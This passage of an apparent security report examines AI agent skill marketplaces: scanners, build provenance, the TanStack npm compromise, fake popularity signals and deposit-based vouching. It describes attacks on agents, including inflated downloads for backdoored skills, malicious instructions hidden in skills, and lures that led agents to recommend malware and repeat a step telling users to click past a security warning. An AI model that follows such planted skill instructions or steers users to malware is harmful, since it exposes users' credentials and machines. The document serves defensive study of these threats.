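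Counting skills gives a clearer idea of the work for a reviewer:

| Recommended action | Skills | Share of registry |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory security review, because several steps appear to form an attack | 2,490 | 5.0% |
| Review in context, because something looks suspicious | 8,389 | 16.8% |
| Correct the documentation | 28,940 | 57.9% |

Unit 42's *Trust No Skill*, a summary for security teams, puts the last group at 72.5%. The paper's figure is more plausible because its three groups add up to almost exactly 80%, the share of skills with a mismatch.

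### How far to trust the split between careless and malicious

The 18.9% is a prediction that depends heavily on the classification rules. One rule labels every undeclared attempt to override or conceal instructions as hijacking, so it is unsurprising that 96% of mismatches in that category were classified as malicious. Another rule treats undeclared use of a credential together with an outgoing connection as credential theft. The analysis doesn't record where the data goes, so a calendar skill that sends its key to the calendar service can be classified as stealing it.

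Other rules lower the figure. The system generally treats declared but unused permissions as harmless, and these make up about 40% of the mismatches it sorted into groups. Among undeclared capabilities alone, the malicious share could be as high as 31%. This figure is more relevant to users because undeclared capabilities can do unexpected harm.

Wu and colleagues also had two people check 150 mismatches. In the 122 cases where both could decide, the evidence supported the claimed capability at least 87.7% of the time. Two language models not used in the original analysis upheld only 61.1% of the claims in a different sample. Neither check covered the labels for intent, so the evidence that a skill can do something undeclared is much stronger than the evidence that its author meant harm.

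The researchers also tested the system as a malware detector on 906 skills. It caught 93% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless ones. But they had generated 360 of the 404 malicious skills themselves, using published attack methods. The system caught 28 of the 44 real ones, while the same language model caught only 14 when it read the skills without the structured evidence. The comparison helps, but the system still missed more than a third of the real malware, so its approval alone isn't enough to establish that a skill is safe.

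The comparison also can't catch a malicious author who declares everything. If the author states that the skill reads credentials and sends them to a server, there is no mismatch, even if the server belongs to a criminal. Users still have to judge whether the declared capabilities make sense for the task.

When a skill is short, users can roughly compare its description with its contents by hand. They can list what the description promises, then read SKILL.md and any scripts, looking for credentials, network access or secrecy that the description doesn't mention. An undeclared file read is usually harmless, but an undeclared instruction to hide something from the user is a good reason not to install the skill.

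### Build provenance

Reading the source code only helps if the released package came from that source. Many developers build packages on a hosted service such as GitHub Actions, which follows a build script (called a workflow) and publishes the result. Build provenance is the service's signed record of that process.

The record usually follows two standards. In-toto is a format for tying a statement to the hashes of particular files, as VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* explains. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what the statement should contain and grades how well the build service protects it.

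On npm, the JavaScript registry, developers can get such records through trusted publishing. According to GitHub (2025), the developer authorises one workflow and npm accepts releases through this route only from that workflow, and the npm program attaches provenance by default. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it an identity token. The workflow exchanges this token for a Sigstore certificate, which it uses to sign the record.

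Code that runs during the build could alter the record but not the identity details in the certificate. *Details on npm provenance* describes how npm compares the record with those details before accepting a release. Users can check a project's packages with `npm audit signatures`.

The following record belongs to one release of a JavaScript package, as reproduced by Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*:

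| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Package | @tanstack/router-generator, version 1.166.48 |
| Source | The TanStack/router repository on GitHub |
| Branch | main |
| Workflow | release.yml |
| Builder | A machine hosted by GitHub |
| Run | 25691781302, first attempt |

The signature on this record is valid, and the project, branch and workflow are the real ones. The package is malware.

### TanStack

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries, one of which has more than 12 million downloads a week. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious releases across 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) calls the attack the first documented case of a malicious npm package with valid SLSA provenance.

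The attackers didn't need a maintainer's password. They proposed a change from their own copy of the code, and a badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the trusted repository's access. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded components that different workflows share. When the release workflow later loaded the cache, the altered files took the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish directly to npm. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321*, the attackers didn't modify the release workflow.

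Every field in the record was therefore true. GitHub's machine had run TanStack's release workflow on the main branch, and a user who checked for the expected project and workflow would have found both. The record has no field for whether the code in that run was what the maintainers intended.

The workflow's tests failed, so its normal publishing step never ran, yet new packages appeared on npm, which was a clue outside the record. SLSA (2026) notes that an alert for releases from failed runs would have caught this within minutes, but the usual tools for verifying provenance don't check whether a run succeeded. TanStack learned of the attack from outside researchers, according to InfoQ (2026).

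Kurmi and others reported that the packages had provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3. The SLSA project disputes this and puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2. Level 2 requires the service to authenticate the record but not to isolate builds from each other. Level 3 requires that one build can't plant files in another's cache or reach the signing secrets. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but its explanation fits the attack, which relied on being able to do both.

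Better isolation would have blocked this route, but it wouldn't stop a malicious maintainer or a harmful change that a reviewer had approved. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance doesn't guarantee that a package is free of malicious code. Provenance gives users a link to the source and build instructions, which they still have to judge.

Provenance is most useful against impostors. Someone who publishes a lookalike package can't easily get a record that names the real project's repository. If a project's releases normally have provenance and the latest one doesn't, that is a reason to wait, though the cause may be innocent. The OpenJS Foundation warns that small naming errors in a project's settings can silently break provenance.

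For AI agents, this mostly concerns tool servers and plugins built from packages. The same worm later infected more than 170 packages, and Kurmi's list includes several that appear from their names to be tool servers, such as @squawk/mcp and cmux-agent-mcp. A text-only skill has no build to record, so provenance adds little to a signature and a link to the source.

### Badges and allowlists

Few users will open a provenance record or read a skill card. They are more likely to see a badge that summarises someone else's checks. npm, for example, shows a checkmark on packages with provenance, and a user could easily take it to mean that the code is safe.

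The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland argues that the checkmark would not have helped when an attacker took over the logged-in session of a maintainer of Axios, another JavaScript library. This is right if the attacker can start the official release workflow from such a session. Otherwise, trusted publishing could still stop the attack if the project accepts releases only from that workflow.

The meaning of a badge can also change. NVIDIA's "NVIDIA-Verified" label originally meant that NVIDIA had catalogued, scanned and signed a skill and given it a skill card. The label now also covers the live evaluation. An older skill with the label may not have gone through that evaluation, and a user can check by looking for its BENCHMARK.md file.

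An allowlist goes further than a badge because the software treats certain publishers differently. Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant from Nous Research, has one built in. It scans every skill a user installs from an online source and combines the result with the source's trust level. The table takes the trust levels from Nous Research's *Skills System* and the rules from MolTrust's *Hermes Agent's skill trust model is a four-repo allowlist* (2026), which reports what a developer found in the Hermes Agent code.

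| Source of the skill | If the scan advises caution | If the scan finds danger |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied with Hermes | Installs | Installs |
| Trusted repositories | Installs | Blocked |
| Everyone else | Blocked, unless the user adds `--force` | Blocked |

In June 2026 the trusted list contained four repositories, belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and NVIDIA. Other publishers can join only if the maintainers change Hermes's core code. MolTrust objects that a publisher who has released good skills for a year has the same standing as one who opened an account five minutes ago, and proposes letting publishers prove their identity instead. The company sells identity checks for agents, so it would benefit from this change, but it concedes that a verified identity doesn't make a publisher safe.

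The short allowlist is unfair to good publishers who are unknown, but it is hard to manipulate. An attacker can't get onto it by opening accounts or buying stars, and would have to break into one of four well-known repositories or get a harmful change accepted there. The allowlist would then make things worse, because Hermes would install the skill despite a cautionary scan result.

Large companies are more likely to be careless than malicious. They have little reason to publish malware, but they do publish flawed extensions. Hookify, the plugin that leaked local secrets in Pluto Security's test, was in Anthropic's official marketplace. A scanner might report a flaw like that as a cautionary finding, but Hermes doesn't stop for cautionary findings in trusted repositories.

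For everyone else's skills, the block's protection depends on whether users review a skill before overriding the block with `--force`. Nous Research advises them to do so, but three of the sample install commands in its documentation already include `--force`, so a user who copies one overrides any cautionary result in advance.

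## Reading stars, downloads, reviews and vouching

When a publisher isn't on any allowlist, most people look at how other users have responded to the skill, such as through stars, downloads and complaints. The most popular skills can reach many machines. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the top 10% of ClawHub's skills received 46.93% of all downloads.

A large number of stars, downloads, reviews or vouches is good evidence that a skill is safe only if many separate people produced it and would have noticed any harm. Fake users are easy to create, and real users may not notice that a skill is stealing from them if it also does its job.

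### What each number counts

| Signal | What it counts | What faking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | Accounts that clicked a button on the repository's page | $0.10 to $2.00 per star (2024 prices) |
| ClawHub downloads | Requests for the files, ignoring repeats from one user or address within an hour | Many network addresses, or a flaw in the counter |
| ClawHub installs | Logged-in users whose software reported an install | One account per install |
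| skills.sh installs | Anonymous install reports, with repeats removed hourly | Automated installs that look like separate machines |
| Reviews and comments | Text that users post | An account and a few sentences |
| User reports | Complaints from signed-in users | An account and a stated reason |
| Account age | Time since the publisher joined | Waiting |

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, collected star prices from sellers they found through Google. The cheapest rate was $10 for 100 stars.

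Popularity numbers from different sites aren't comparable. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of 6,309 listings, had to analyse popularity separately on each of its two marketplaces because skillsmp shows stars and ClawHub shows downloads. Stars apply to a whole repository, so a new skill can show stars that people gave the repository for older work.

ClawHub's install counts don't show whether users were satisfied with a skill, or even whether they kept it. According to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, ClawHub counts each logged-in user once and does not subtract those who uninstall. Even the figure for "current" installs includes people who have removed the skill.

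Downloads are an even looser measure. One guide on ClawHub, last updated six days earlier, had 86 downloads and no reported installs. Some of those downloads may have come from people who weren't logged in, but software also downloads packages to scan or copy them. For Tenable's *Download pumping*, researchers published a test package on npm and changed only the version number between releases. Each release drew about 136 downloads. At that rate, a publisher could reach 10,000 downloads by releasing 74 versions of a package that nobody uses.

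On skills.sh, install counts come from the program that installs the skills. Vercel, which runs the site, removes repeats using a fingerprint that is discarded after each hourly calculation. The same machine can therefore apparently be counted again an hour later. If it were counted every hour and no other check caught the repeats, it would add about 1,000 installs in six weeks.

The same guide quotes an error message with a 14-day minimum, so ClawHub seems to have tightened its one-week rule for publishers' GitHub accounts. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* gives no number and says only that the account must be "old enough to pass the upload gate". Doubling the wait does little to stop a patient attacker, who can open fifty accounts on the same day and wait for all of them at once.

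### Two fake bestsellers on ClawHub

Early in 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a ClawHub skill called "What Would Elon Do?", as 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reported. It contained a harmless backdoor. In The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*, O'Reilly said that the download counter had no rate limit and didn't check for repeat requests, so he requested the file in a loop until the count passed 4,000. The skill reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment.

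Visitors who looked beyond the number may not have learned much more. Lee reports in *The ClawHub Malware Incident* that the site mainly displayed SKILL.md, while the payload was in a second file that SKILL.md referred to. ClawKit's *What Would Elon Do?*, a page in a separate skill directory, labels the skill "Official Verified" directly above text explaining that it is a security demonstration.

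By March, ClawHub limited how fast anyone could download and didn't count repeat downloads within the hour. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how the security company's researchers got around both limits. They read the site's public source code and found that anyone could directly call the function that added one to the count. They then published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars and requested more than 20,000 extra downloads, and the skill reached first place in its category within minutes.

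Over the next six days, the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, and each run sent the user's name and network domain to Silverfort. OpenClaw fixed the flaw within a day of hearing about it.

Neither experiment included an identical skill with an honest count for comparison, so they can't show how many of these users the fake count persuaded. Silverfort's figure counts runs rather than users, and one user could account for dozens of runs. But both experiments show that an outsider could set the count to almost anything, and that real people then ran the code.

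Other marketplaces have the same problem. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* reports that people tried to inflate their install counts within days of the site's launch. Vercel now uses an AI agent to look for suspicious patterns, such as installs that arrive evenly around the clock, several repositories that surge at the same moment, or sudden growth with no tweet or tutorial to explain it. A person reviews each finding, and Vercel then discounts the inflated installs or drops the source from the rankings. This should catch crude attempts, but an attacker who adds installs slowly, during the day and after posting a tutorial, would be much harder to spot.

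### Six million suspected fake stars

In the largest study of fake popularity, He and colleagues searched the public records of GitHub, where many skills are stored, for two patterns. The records covered July 2019 to December 2024 and included 326 million stars. The first pattern was an account that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else. The second was a group of at least 50 accounts that acted together on at least 10 repositories, giving each one 25 or more stars within 30 days. Someone who sells stars and promises fast delivery can hardly avoid producing one of these patterns.

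The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Some were on honest projects, probably because fake accounts star famous repositories to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only repositories where more than a tenth of all stars were fake and where, in at least one month, fake stars numbered at least 50 and made up more than half of the stars gained. That left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts. At the peak, in July 2024, 16.66% of repositories that gained 50 or more stars that month appeared to have a fake-star campaign.

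Nobody can confirm from public data that a particular star was bought, so the researchers tested their method indirectly. The method found 81% of the repositories in a malware campaign that others had already documented. GitHub had also deleted 90% of the flagged repositories, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. That is good evidence that most of the flagged repositories were bad, though GitHub may have deleted them for reasons unrelated to stars.

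Most of the deleted repositories had names that advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers infer that many contained malware. The repositories that stayed online were more mixed. In a sample classified by hand, 22.6% were spam or phishing and 16.6% were AI projects, including research code and start-up products. Fake stars are therefore a reason for suspicion but not proof of malice, because the buyer may be a founder trying to impress investors.

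Fake stars did little to help anyone build a lasting project. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with a 0.07% increase in real stars the following month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars, and after two months the association turned negative. This doesn't protect users, because someone spreading malware only needs the stars to work for a week, and 84% of the repositories were active for less than ten days.

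### FakeGit

Many malicious repositories don't need high star or download counts. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes FakeGit, a campaign with about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories under about 6,600 profiles. More than 800 of the repositories posed as skills or tool servers, in a wave that peaked in April 2026.

One malicious repository had 63 stars and copied the name of awesome-claude-skills, a real collection with more than 67,000. Another belonged to the profile Naveenkm007, which imitated an established developer, Naveenkm07. The instructions were to download a ZIP file and run the program inside, which installed StealC, malware that steals passwords, cookies and active login sessions.

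Island lists the star counts of six of these repositories: 90, 63, 32, 19, 10 and 5. The method He and colleagues used excludes any repository with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars, so it could not have flagged four of the six even if every star was fake. A small number of fake stars is cheap to buy, looks natural on a niche tool and does not trigger fraud detectors.

Island also found more than 600 listings for the campaign's repositories on public directories, including LobeHub, Glama and MCP.so. Some directories had copied the attackers' installation instructions, including the link to the malware. Island couldn't tell whether the attackers had submitted the listings or the directories had collected them automatically. Either way, a tool's presence on several directories doesn't mean that anyone has checked it independently for each one.

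Island measured more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories. As with other download counts, this total may include scanners, repeat downloads and inflation by the attackers, so it is not a count of victims.

### Agents that read the same signals

People increasingly ask an agent to find an extension for them. Island tested whether an agent would recommend a FakeGit repository without being given a link.

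| Agent | What the researchers asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A free skill for cinematic prompts, with installation instructions | Recommended a harmless skill, but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated its instructions |
| Gemini | A free Walmart tool server | Gave the malicious repository as its first recommendation |
| ChatGPT | The same | Listed three options and named the malicious one as the best place to start |

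Claude Code repeated instructions that included clicking "Run anyway" if Windows displayed a security warning. In other runs, it examined the repository more closely and refused to recommend it. Island published only these examples and no failure rates, so the test shows that the mistake happens but not how often. Island also sells a browser for companies worried about such attacks.

The Walmart repository had five stars, so a popularity rule would have excluded it. Some agents have such a rule. Codaone's *find skills*, a copy of a Vercel skill for finding other skills, has the agent prefer anything with at least 1,000 installs and be sceptical of repositories with fewer than 100 stars. This would filter out only the laziest attackers, because others can read the thresholds in the same file and spend $10 to get past them.

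Silverfort's experiment showed the opposite mistake. Its researchers asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked the skill they had inflated and explained that it had the highest score, which ClawHub calculates partly from downloads.

Wording can sway an agent too. *Skills registry threat models* (2026) cites a study in which four models chose between a skill and an equivalent copy with a manipulated description. On average, the models picked the manipulated copy 77.6% of the time, and phrases such as "officially verified" made them more likely to pick it. OpenClaw's *Publishing* now bars publishers from using "verified", "trusted" and similar words as topic labels. The rule applies to labels, so publishers can presumably still use these words in descriptions.

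### Why fake accounts are hard to keep out

A Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many, works against any system that counts accounts. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur proved that without a central authority to certify identities, these attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions, such as all participants having similar computing power and proving it simultaneously. GitHub acts as a central authority for marketplaces that rely on its accounts, but it doesn't certify that each person has only one account.

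Accounts that are easy to create also let a cheat abandon a ruined name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modelled this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). They found that cooperation can survive, but newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built a record. Distrusting an unknown publisher is therefore reasonable, even though most unknown publishers are honest. Friedman and Resnick also considered two alternatives to this initial distrust, an entry fee and an authority that gives each person one permanent pseudonym.

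A marketplace can also stop treating all accounts as equal. EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina proposed for file-sharing networks in 2003, begins with a few accounts that the operator already trusts. Trust then flows from each account to those it vouches for:

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Here t is the list of scores, C records how each account divides its vouches, p is the list of trusted starting points, and a is the share of trust that returns to them at each step.

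Suppose a is 0.2 and Ana is the only starting point. Ana vouches only for Ben, and Ben only for Ana. A stranger, Cy, vouches for Ben, but nobody vouches for Cy. The equations are:

Ana = 0.2 + 0.8 × Ben

Ben = 0.8 × Ana + 0.8 × Cy

Cy = 0

Ana scores 0.56 and Ben 0.44. Cy could open a thousand accounts that all vouch for him, which would put him far ahead in a simple vote count. He would still score zero here, because those accounts also score zero and have nothing to pass on.

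The protection lasts until somebody makes a mistake. The table shows what happens if Ben gives half his vouching to Cy, and what happens if Cy then opens one fake account and Cy and that account vouch only for each other.

| Situation | Ana | Ben | Cy | Fake account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trusted vouches for Cy | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben gives Cy half his vouching | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.18 | – |
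| Cy and a fake account then vouch for each other | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Cy ends up with more trust than the person who vouched for him because he circulates trust instead of passing it back. So under weighted vouching, an attack depends on whether the attacker can fool one well-connected person rather than on how many accounts he has. That is harder than buying stars, but people who impersonate developers for a living will try it.

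He and colleagues recommend a related change for GitHub, giving more weight to stars from active users and from developers who have adopted the software. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) similarly advises marketplaces to weight verified installation outcomes above raw downloads.

### When a good name is worth keeping

Reputation can also deter a publisher who is tempted to turn on existing users. Suppose honest work earns π a month, a dollar due next month is worth δ today, and a betrayal would bring in G once and end the honest income. A publisher who cares only about money stays honest if

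δπ / (1 − δ) > G

With an income of $200 a month and a monthly discount factor of 0.98, the left side is 200 × 0.98 / 0.02, or $9,800. If the skill could steal $50,000 in cryptocurrency, the publisher's reputation would be worth less than a fifth of the theft. The reputation would be worth more than the theft only if honest income exceeded about $1,020 a month.

Even the $9,800 loss depends on betrayal ending the publisher's career. If a new account could reach the same income in six months, the publisher would lose only about $1,120, the value of those six months' income. A 5% chance each month that the skill becomes obsolete would also lower the value of staying honest, from $9,800 to about $2,700.

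The calculation leaves out conscience and the risk of prison, and most people don't steal even when it would pay. It is useful for showing which publishers a reputation restrains. A large company would lose far more than $50,000 if its skill robbed customers. A hobbyist who gives a skill away has no income from it to lose, and an intruder using a stolen account loses nothing, because the reputation is someone else's.

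### Vouching with money

If a publisher's reputation is worth too little, the publisher could add a deposit. AgentVouch's *Should You Let Your Agent Install That Skill?* proposes a marketplace in which skill authors put up money and other people back them with their own. Users could dispute bad behaviour, and the author and backers would lose their money if the dispute succeeded. Each skill's page shows these deposits and disputes alongside an automatic scan.

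The idea addresses the Sybil problem directly. A publisher can still open ten accounts and vouch for himself, but he risks his own money on all ten deposits.

The problem is the size of the deposit. In the example above, the publisher would need to deposit at least $40,200, on top of a reputation worth $9,800, assuming that users always catch the theft. If they catch it half the time, the deposit rises to $90,200, and nobody would deposit that much to publish a calendar skill. Smaller deposits would still help against bulk campaigns. At $100 a skill, the operator behind ClawHavoc would have had to deposit $33,500 for 335 listings.

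AgentVouch also plans to share revenue from paid skills with the people who vouch for the skills' authors. That gives them a reason to look for good authors early, but it also rewards them for backing whatever sells. They would be careful about safety only if they expected to lose their deposits after a theft.

That expectation would be premature, because an AgentVouch deposit is currently closer to a public endorsement than to a guarantee. The system runs on Solana's devnet, a test network whose tokens have no real value, and AgentVouch describes the loss of deposits as something for the long run. It also acknowledges that it hasn't settled who would judge disputes, or how to keep them fair at scale. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether an undeclared network request was theft or sloppy programming, and people's deposits would depend on the decision.

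### Are popular skills safer?

The best evidence that popular skills are safer is that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported a clean result for the skills.sh top 100, while individual critical detectors flagged up to 10.9% of skills on ClawHub. But this compares the most popular skills on one site with all skills on another, and the researchers call the comparison difficult. The gap could come from popularity, from differences between the sites or from both.

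Studies of ClawHub alone are less encouraging. *SkillProbe* (2026) describes a "popularity paradox", in which a skill's popularity had little to do with its security. Xiong and Zhang found that download counts did not consistently predict which skills stayed listed once they accounted for a skill's age. Staying listed is a rough measure, though, since honest authors also take down their own work.

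JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* describes omnicogg, a malicious ClawHub skill that passed 5,000 downloads in less than three weeks. Rotifer reported that the most downloaded skill on ClawHub, with 311,000 downloads, had been flagged as suspicious and had vanished from the download interface. A suspicious flag on ClawHub is weak evidence of malice, but this one means that the skill's safety was still in question after hundreds of thousands of downloads.

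The most-used skills on a well-run site are probably malicious less often than average, because more researchers look at them and an attacker has more to lose from early discovery. Nobody has measured how large the difference is. Further down the rankings, where a few thousand installs may come from a script, popularity is better evidence that a skill is useful than that it is safe.

### What users and researchers have caught

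The strongest argument for community signals is that thousands of people may notice something one person would miss. ClawHub relied on this when it added a report button in February 2026. Each user could have up to 20 active reports, and the site automatically hid any skill with more than three reports.

There is little evidence that ordinary users catch malicious skills this way. Specialists found most of the known cases. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users* lists 386 malicious skills that its team discovered. The five that Unit 42 found were still available months after the button appeared, so either nobody had reported them or the reports had not been enough to get them removed. After Unit 42 complained, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

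He and colleagues had a similar experience on GitHub, where all 130 phishing repositories they reported were gone by August 2025. One malicious repository in their study had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes, and contained code that stole cryptocurrency. Someone, presumably a victim, had opened a discussion there to warn that it hid malware. A single detailed complaint like this can outweigh a hundred endorsements, because the reader can check it.

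Reports are open to abuse too. Under ClawHub's original rule, four accounts could hide an honest competitor's skill. *Skills registry threat models* points out that the abuse could be worse in systems that limit only active reports. If a report stops counting towards the limit once the skill disappears, the same few accounts can hide one skill after another indefinitely. OpenClaw's documentation still included the automatic hiding rule in May. OpenClaw's newer *Moderation and Account Safety* mentions no threshold, leaves the decision to moderators and warns that people can lose their accounts for false reports. This makes abuse harder, but a genuine report may now have to wait for a moderator.

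Waiting a few days before installing a new release makes a user less likely to be the one who discovers that it is malicious. Some package managers for ordinary software hold back new releases for 24 to 72 hours for this reason, though *Skills registry threat models* notes that this is not yet common for skills. Waiting helps only if somebody else examines the release in the meantime, which is much more likely for a popular skill than for an obscure one.

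The most useful signals are those that took people time and effort to produce. He and colleagues found that accounts in fake-star campaigns rarely opened issues, proposed code changes or wrote comments. About 15% of the accounts had more realistic activity, so a determined seller can fake some of these signals too. But two years of bug reports from different people, with replies from the publisher and matching fixes, would take far more work to fake than a star count.

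Even a genuine record may have been earned by a previous publisher. Tessl's *clawhub moderation* explains that when a ClawHub package is transferred to a new owner, it keeps its statistics, releases and history. Before relying on a long record, a user should check that the account that earned it still publishes the package.

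## Reading a marketplace's scan verdict

Most skills have no community record. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's listings in June 2026 had neither a star nor a comment, while 99.51% showed at least one automated review status. For most listings, the scan verdict is the only visible sign of any review since upload.

A "clean" verdict means that pattern rules, antivirus engines and a language model didn't find enough in the skill's files to flag it. Unlike a behavioural test, the verdict doesn't show what the skill does when it runs.

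### How ClawHub reaches a verdict

At first, ClawHub relied on VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw's *VirusTotal Partnership*, a "benign" result approved a skill automatically, "suspicious" added a warning but left the skill available, and "malicious" blocked downloads. By the end of May 2026 there was more to the process. Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe four parts:

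1. Static analysis searches the text and code for patterns such as dangerous shell commands, exposed passwords and untrusted download sources.
2. VirusTotal collects the results of about 70 antivirus engines on the bundled files and checks the reputation of web addresses.
3. SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner, uses rules and a language model to assess what the instructions and declared permissions would let an agent do.
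4. ClawScan, ClawHub's own review system, passes all this to another language model, along with details about the skill's origin. That model returns the final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious.

ClawHub has since added A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, although OpenClaw notes that it can't block an installation by itself. The review mainly checks whether a skill's name, requested access and contents are consistent. ClawHub says that gpt-5-mini, a small model, rated one skill benign in March because its code and instructions matched its stated purpose of scraping ClawHub pages.

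Even a VirusTotal result can come from reading a skill's files rather than running them. A "Pass" that ClawHub displayed in May was based on a written summary of what the skill's files describe and implement. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports that OpenClaw linked this approach to behavioural analysis because it sends the whole bundle to VirusTotal's Code Insight. Code Insight is a language model that reads the files, so it only predicts how the skill will behave.

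The difference matters most when a skill downloads something. A scanner can find the address in the skill's text, but it may never examine the program that the server sends. A test run can record the download and what the program does next, if both happen during the test.

Users can also mistake missing data for a clean scan. According to OpenClaw, an audit displays "No VirusTotal findings" when ClawHub has no antivirus counts to summarise.

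### Three scanners that rarely agree

Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared the first three scanners on 67,453 skills. The table shows, for each final ClawScan verdict, how often each scanner flagged a skill, meaning it returned "suspicious" or worse.

| Scanner | All skills | Verdict clean (41,743) | Verdict suspicious (25,504) | Verdict malicious (206) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
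| VirusTotal | 7.8% | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 6.6% | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |
| None of the three | 47.2% | 63.4% | 20.9% | 24.3% |

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the total. For 81.9% of these, only one scanner raised the flag. All three flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of the marketplace.

Some of that overlap is luck, since two scanners that flagged skills at random would sometimes pick the same ones. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

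κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of skills on which two scanners agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. κ is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. VirusTotal and SkillSpector agree on 53.3% of skills, and chance would give 51.1%, so their κ is 0.045. The highest κ for any pair was only 0.082, between static analysis and SkillSpector.

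The scanners look for different things, so low agreement doesn't mean they are broken. One skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer got SkillSpector's maximum risk score of 100 but a clean verdict. It does use the login from the user's desktop app, but its description makes that clear. A skill for controlling Roku televisions got a suspicious verdict, even though a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it, because it barely mentioned that commands could also arrive through Telegram.

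SkillSpector's 6.8% in the last column of the table mostly reflects missing scans, so it is not evidence that SkillSpector overlooks malware. Of the 206 malicious skills, 192 had no SkillSpector result, and SkillSpector flagged all 14 of the others. Koc and colleagues explain the apparent gap between SkillSpector and antivirus engines differently. They say that malware sits in bundled code, which antivirus engines scan, while SkillSpector concentrates on instructions and permissions.

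VirusTotal's 72.8% is hard to interpret for another reason. The final verdicts are also automated, and GPT-5.5 produced nearly all of them with VirusTotal's result as part of its input. If VirusTotal wrongly flagged a skill and GPT-5.5 repeated the error, it would appear in the table as a success for VirusTotal. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest human review of disputed cases as the next step. Their finding that the scanners disagree is much firmer, because it doesn't depend on the verdicts being right.

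Xiong and Zhang had two reviewers with security experience examine 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scan results. ClawHub's language-model scanner had flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. The reviewers would also have flagged 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. They were looking for anything that deserved a second look, including privacy and financial concerns, so these are not rates for malware. The skills also came from a pool of only 276 whose files hadn't changed since March.

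### Malicious code and malicious instructions

A scanner's detection rate, the share of malicious skills it flags, can only be measured on skills known to be malicious. *MalSkillBench* assembled 3,944 of them. A language model generated 3,214 of these by building known attacks into skills modelled on harmless ones.

They then checked that each attack was real. A coding agent used the skill in a sandbox while monitoring software recorded network connections, file access and new processes. They added the skill to the collection if the record contained an expected sign of the attack, or if a second language model was at least 70% confident that the attack had occurred. Two reviewers later examined 300 of these skills and agreed with every label.

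The check was weaker for malicious instructions, which may leave no trace in the system records. A skill also passed if the agent recognised the instruction and refused to follow it. For these skills, the label shows that an attack was present, but not necessarily that it worked.

The researchers ran 12 detectors on the collection, counting two tools twice because each has a mode with a language model and one without. They also tested 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which they assumed were harmless. These four results show the main pattern:

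| Detector | Malicious code caught | Malicious instructions caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 23.4% |
| A.I.G | 99.2% | 74.8% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 36.6% |
| Cisco, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 9.6% |

The paper's abstract describes the strongest detector as collapsing on malicious instructions, which doesn't fit Sentry's 97.6%. The other detectors do perform worse on malicious instructions than on malicious code. Code that opens a connection to an attacker's server contains a specific pattern that a rule can match, but an instruction to install a helper program or to answer in a certain way may be normal, depending on what the skill is for. A.I.G caught only 35.8% of the skills that made an agent insert biased or false content into its answers.

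Sentry is thorough, but it flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless skills. VirusTotal flagged only four of the 4,000, but this comparison favours it because those skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

### Why VirusTotal's score moved by 66 points

VirusTotal ranks near the bottom of the detectors on the full collection, where it caught 21.6% of the malicious skills, but among the best on the 703 malicious skills that came from real attacks, where it caught 87.9%.

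Most of the real malicious skills repeat the fake-prerequisite trick. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the 609 that delivered malware, but only about 13 of the other 94. It caught 9.1% of the skills that stole credentials.

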